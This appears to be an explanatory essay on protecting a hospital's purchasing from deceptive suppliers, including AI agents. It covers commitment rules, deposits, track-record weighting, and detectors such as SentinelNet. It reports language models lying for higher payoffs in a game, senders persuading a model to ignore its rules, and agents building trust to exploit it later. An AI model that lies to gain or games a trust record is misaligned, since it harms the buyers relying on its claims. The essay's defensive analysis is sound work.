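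*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a critic that only has to understand the argument well enough to pick out claims on which the conclusion depends heavily, without knowing which claim is false. The paper proves that its protocol is the best possible for debates that break a problem into smaller ones, provided the judge only answers questions put to it. These replies are mathematical results about idealised debaters, but a hospital can already apply the principle behind prover-estimator debate by counting an argument that nobody can check against the supplier who makes it.

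### Rules fixed in advance

A hospital that can run only one test should be careful about who chooses it. Suppose a pump is suitable only if both its battery and its alarm are good, each is good 70% of the time, and the hospital buys whenever the part it tests passes. If the supplier chooses the part, it will pick a good one whenever it can. The hospital then makes the right decision 58% of the time, only slightly better than the 51% it would achieve by never buying. If the hospital picks the part at random, it is right 79% of the time.

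Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied problems of this kind in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), in which a listener can check only one of two facts and commits in advance to how it will check and respond. Commitment matters because a rule can look wasteful once it works. If random tests have driven away the suppliers of bad pumps, further tests seem to waste money, but bad pumps will return if the hospital stops testing.

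Fixed rules can also block some kinds of manipulation. If the hospital sets its criteria and their weights before it opens any offer, a supplier can't add a new criterion by pretending it was already agreed. If the hospital refuses every offer that expires before its checks are complete, suppliers gain nothing from artificial deadlines. Ordinary software that can withhold the order should enforce these rules, because a sender might persuade a language model to ignore a rule written in its instructions.

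The main drawback is inflexibility. In a real shortage, a strict rule about deadlines could leave the hospital without pumps. Suppliers may also design their products and paperwork to satisfy a published rule, so the hospital should announce its criteria but keep secret which part it will test.

### Deposits and penalties

Checks deter more lies when a supplier has more to lose. Suppose a false claim earns the supplier *G* if the hospital believes it and costs the supplier *P* if the hospital catches it. Lying is then profitable on average only if the hospital catches less than *G*/(*G* + *P*) of false claims. In the earlier example, *G* was $100,000 and *P* was $50,000, so the hospital had to catch two in three. If the supplier also puts down a $350,000 deposit that it loses when caught, *P* rises to $400,000 and the hospital needs to catch only one in five.

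Honest suppliers bear some of this cost. Suppose 4% of an honest supplier's claims are mistaken and the hospital catches one mistake in five. The supplier then loses an average of $2,800 in deposits per claim, so it will charge more or claim less. A small supplier may be unable to raise the $350,000 deposit. If the hospital kept the deposits, it would gain from declaring true claims false, so an independent party should hold the money and rule on disputes.

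In MixTalk, penalties didn't make honesty the most profitable policy. GPT-4.1 mini made almost no false claims as a sender and averaged a payoff of 0.46, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking made many and averaged 0.52. The gap is small and may reflect the models' general ability as much as their dishonesty. Penalties also don't prevent some lies. In the larger games, Kimi scored 0.20 for misstating attributes the receiver could check and 0.40 for misstating those it couldn't.

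### Weighting agents by their record

A hospital that deals with the same agents repeatedly can give more weight to those that have been right more often. Suppose an agent recommends one of two equally likely options. By Bayes' rule, the recommendation shifts the odds to 9 to 1 if the agent is right 90% of the time, but only to 1.5 to 1 if it is right 60% of the time. Five independent 60% agents that agree shift the odds to about 7.6 to 1, so the single 90% agent should outweigh all five.

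Short records are easy to misread. An adviser that is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten recommendations right. If the hospital tries ten advisers of that quality, one or two will probably look excellent by luck.

Agents can also score one another without waiting for outcomes. In *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025), a small model trained on simulated attacks scores every message in a group discussion. After each round, the protected agents permanently block the lowest-scoring senders. The system classified 86% to 92% of agents correctly, although the paper's summary describes detection as near perfect. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones. Under the strongest attacks, group accuracy recovered to between 83% and 88% by the third round, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack.

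These scores measure the quality of a few messages, not how often an agent has been right. The system also blocks a fixed number of agents in every round, so it would block honest agents even in a group with no attackers. Feng and Pan argue that an attacker couldn't evade it by imitating good messages or distorting the discussion gradually, but they didn't test this.

A long record of real outcomes is harder to fake, but a patient sender can build one honestly on small orders and exploit it on a large one, just as it could with the vigilance harness's trust score. A perfect record on $1,000 orders is weak evidence of how a supplier will behave when a lie would earn it a fortune. The record also covers only claims whose truth the hospital eventually learned, so the supplier may have told undetected lies.

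The hospital can limit the damage by tying the size of an order to what the supplier would lose if caught lying. If the supplier expects to earn $100,000 from future business with the hospital and the hospital catches half of all false claims, a lie worth more than $100,000 is profitable despite the risk. For a larger order, the hospital should demand a deposit or check the decisive claims itself. A supplier that plans to close or change its name has no future business to lose, so its record offers no protection.
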